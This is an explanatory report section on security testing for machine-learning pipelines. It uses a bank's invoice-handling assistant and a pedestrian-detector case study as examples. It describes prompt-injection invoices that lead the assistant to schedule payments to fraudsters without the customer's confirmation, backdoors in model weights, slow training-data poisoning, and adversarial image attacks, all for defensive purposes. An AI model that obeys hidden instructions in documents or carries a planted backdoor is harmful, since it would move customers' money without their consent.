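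Scanning the weights for backdoors takes longer, and its false-alarm rate is uncertain. For the weekly versions, the bank can run this scan overnight and raise a ticket if the scan finds something. For a newly downloaded model, a finding should block the release, because the bank can wait and has no earlier version of its own to fall back on. A slightly slower response time also raises only a ticket.

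On Tuesday, a programmer changes the payments tool so that it can schedule payments. Static analysis, dependency scanning, a search for exposed passwords and the automated tests finish in about ten minutes, and a colleague reviews the code that afternoon. A failed test, an exposed password or a serious flaw in the new lines blocks the change. Minor warnings and flaws in unchanged lines raise tickets.

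The model file hasn't changed, so it doesn't need another scan. But a hidden instruction can now request a payment scheduled for next month, which a customer may be less likely to notice. The pipeline therefore also uploads invoices that request scheduled payments, and it blocks the release if any payment goes through without the customer's confirmation. A team that ran only code checks after code changes would miss this vulnerability.

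On Thursday, a product manager adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. A colleague reads the edit in five minutes, and the pipeline then runs the same attack and task tests as on Monday. Attacks succeed no more often than before, but the assistant now leaves out the supplier's account number for many ordinary invoices. The fall in correct replies is clearly larger than the gate allows, so the edit doesn't go live. If the replies were correct but still too long, the manager would get a ticket.

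Staff take much longer to read conversations and code than the automated tests take to run. Adding servers would therefore save little time, while a more accurate judge would leave staff with fewer conversations to read.

The bank also has to set up the triggers. In Promptfoo's sample pipelines, a scan of changed files starts when someone changes a model file in the code repository. The bank's new weights go from the training server to storage, so the training job has to start the scan. The sample for proposed changes blocks only on critical findings and ignores the scanner's exit code, so a scan that crashes without writing a report might not block the change. Promptfoo has a stricter production setting that blocks on any finding, and the bank should use it for scans of new weights.

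### Reporting findings in one format

Staff are more likely to deal with findings that are all in one place. The usual format for sharing code scan results is SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format). Each result can contain a rule, a severity, a message and a location, and one tracker can collect results from several scanners. ModelAudit, Promptfoo's model-file scanner, can also write SARIF. A dangerous instruction in a model file fits the format fairly well because the result can give that file as its location.

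An invoice that fools the assistant on 6 of 40 attempts fits much less well. According to GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, the site displays a result only if it has a location, and recognises repeated results by a fingerprint based on a line of the file. The failure may involve the weights, the prompt and the payments tool together, so any single location is somewhat arbitrary. GitHub also shows a result beside a proposed change only if the change includes the lines the result points to. If Thursday's prompt edit had made attacks more successful, a result pointing to the payments tool would not have appeared beside the edit. None of the fields GitHub reads is meant for an attack success rate, so testers have to put it in the message.

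Including rates in messages can stop a tracker from recognizing duplicate findings. DefectDojo's *HiddenLayer* describes how the DefectDojo tracker imports results from one company's model scanner. The tracker treats two of these findings as the same if their title, severity and file path match, and it normally takes the title from the message. If the bank used these rules for attack tests, "6 of 40 attempts" one week and "7 of 40" the next would become separate findings. If the bank left the numbers out and gave every weekly model the same file name, the tracker could mistake a new failure for a duplicate of an old one. The importer also skips every result that isn't marked as a failure, so it would leave out inconclusive tests.

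The bank can still use SARIF to alert staff to a problem. Each attack gets a fixed rule name and message, and the result points to the release record. A link leads to the full evidence, including the number of attempts, the judge and the versions tested.

### Repairs, owners and retests

The right repair depends on where the problem is and how quickly the bank has to act.

| Repair | When it is suitable | Owner | Retest |
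|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the code | The flaw is in the bank's software or a library | Developer of that component | The original input, as a permanent test |
| Retrain the model | The model often follows hidden instructions | Data scientist | All attack and task tests, with attacks kept out of training |
| Filter inputs | The bank has to stop a known attack today | Security engineer | Reworded attacks, and ordinary invoices that the filter might block |
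| Reduce permissions | An attack could do serious harm | Owner of the payments tool | Forbidden requests sent straight to the tool |
| Roll back | The new version is worse than the old one | Operations engineer on call | The new attack, against the old version |

Suppose staff confirm that an invoice has led the assistant to request a payment to a fraudster. Retraining might take days, so the engineer on call first turns off the payments tool. The team might then add a filter for that invoice and later make a permanent change to the tool or the model. A filter that blocks only the original invoice doesn't justify turning the tool back on.

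After a rollback, the old version may still have the same weakness, or it may bring back a flaw that the bank has since repaired. Engineers also have to restore all the components together, because last week's weights may not have been tested with this week's prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose a security policy that requires teams to be able to return immediately to the last verified version and to have a "safe mode" model that gives up some performance for security.

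How long a rollback takes may depend on where the old files are. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB of files, a new server was ready in 11.7 seconds when its machine already had a copy, and in 40.7 minutes when the machine had to download one. A real model of that size would probably need extra time to load into memory. The bank should keep the previous release on the same machines as the current one.

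A finding about model behaviour can easily end up with no owner. The data scientist may say the payments tool should have refused the request, while the tool's developer says the request was well formed, and both may be right. One named person should own the finding until the retest passes, even if several people work on the repair, and someone who did not work on it should run the retest.

### The pedestrian-detection case study

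Zhang and colleagues tested their SecMLOps approach on a system that finds pedestrians in street photographs. The case study, published in January 2026, is useful because it measures the defences' drawbacks as well as their benefits. The team used 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from the CityPersons dataset, which covers 27 cities in Germany.

They tested three attacks:

- Data poisoning: with a probability of 10% for each label, they moved the marked centre of a pedestrian to another object, such as a tree or streetlight.
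- Fast gradient sign method (FGSM): they changed an image *x* to *x* + *ε* sign(∇*L*), which moves every pixel a small step *ε* in whichever direction increases the detector's error *L*.
- DeepFool: they repeatedly made small changes to an image until the detector's answer changed, then went slightly further.

The defended version combined four methods. CutMix pastes pieces of training images into one another, which dilutes poisoned examples. Early stopping ends training when results on separate images stop improving. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data. Distillation transfers what the detector has learned to a smaller model.

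The table gives the share of pedestrians that the detector missed, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image. It covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

| Attack | Missed without defences | Missed with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
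| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped a lot against every attack, but they made the detector slightly worse when it wasn't under attack. They also raised the average processing time from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 cm in those extra 8 milliseconds. Security monitoring used an extra 2.3 GB of memory and 12–15% more processor time.

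It is uncertain how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. In a separate experiment, the miss rate without an attack was 11.3% for an undefended detector and 16.35% for one with moderate adversarial training, a gap of five percentage points instead of 1.5. Stronger adversarial training raised the miss rate to 23.65% and took 450 passes through the data instead of 290.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The undefended detector missed 42.8% of small pedestrians under FGSM alone but 38.9% with poisoning added, even though poisoning should have made detection worse. Early stopping and adversarial training sometimes did as well as all four defences together, so the results don't show that a team needs all four.

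The experiment tested ways to make one detector more robust, not the wider SecMLOps approach, which includes eight staff roles, signed training records and rollback plans. Zhang and colleagues did not compare a team that used that approach with one that didn't. The attacks were standard methods, so an attack designed to defeat these defences might do better. The bank's fraud model could use some of the same techniques, but Zhang and colleagues warn against copying their settings to other kinds of system.

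### Gaps in the tools

OpenSSF lists six challenges in securing machine-learning pipelines: unfamiliar threats, the complexity of continuous training, opaque models, frequent retraining, poor provenance and reproducibility, and the difficulty of assessing risk. The list comes from practitioners' experience, and OpenSSF did not measure how common or serious each challenge is.

Better tools will not close every gap, because many defences against the unfamiliar threats only lower an attack's chance of success.

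Continuous training uses many components owned by different teams. A customer's message can pass from the website to a log, then into the training data and next week's model weights. Each of the bank's tools checks only one part of this route, so it is hard to be confident about the whole route.

Frequent retraining lets an attacker poison a model slowly, with a few bad examples a week. If filters compare each week's data only with the previous week's, they may never detect an unusual change. Zhang and colleagues' policy calls for a permanent reference set of verified clean examples, equal to at least 10% of the training data. The bank would need 2,000 conversations, which would take about 17 hours to read at 30 seconds each. It could verify the set once and reuse most of it.

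People can't read a model's logic, so they have to rely on its test scores, which someone could misreport by mistake or on purpose. OpenSSF suggests running important tests inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement of what ran. The statement ties the score to a particular model and dataset. This makes the score harder to fake but doesn't improve the test itself.

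Risk assessment is hard to automate because it involves choosing between goals, such as accuracy and security. In the pedestrian study, a tool could report both miss rates, but someone had to decide whether the protection was worth the extra missed pedestrians.

### One security team or two

The bank could give all this work to one security team, or leave code to its existing team and create another for models. The main argument for a single team is that an attack can involve both. When a hostile invoice succeeds, a team that checks only the code may see a valid payment request, and a team that checks only the model may not know what the tool allows.

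Separate teams can develop deeper expertise, and few people know both machine learning and security well. OpenSSF recommends assigning a security specialist to work inside the machine-learning team. Zhang and colleagues' policy requires both a data scientist and a security engineer to approve every model update. They admit that a small organisation may find eight roles overwhelming, but combining roles makes it easier for one person to approve their own work.

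These recommendations are sensible, but neither OpenSSF nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether joint teams find more flaws or repair them faster. The evidence on adoption of shared records is better, but mixed. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the format too. Kliukovkin found that checking signatures before a model runs is less advanced.

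For the bank, having one pipeline and one list of findings probably matters more than putting code and model specialists in one department. The specialists can keep their own managers if they test the complete assistant together and one person has the authority to stop a release.
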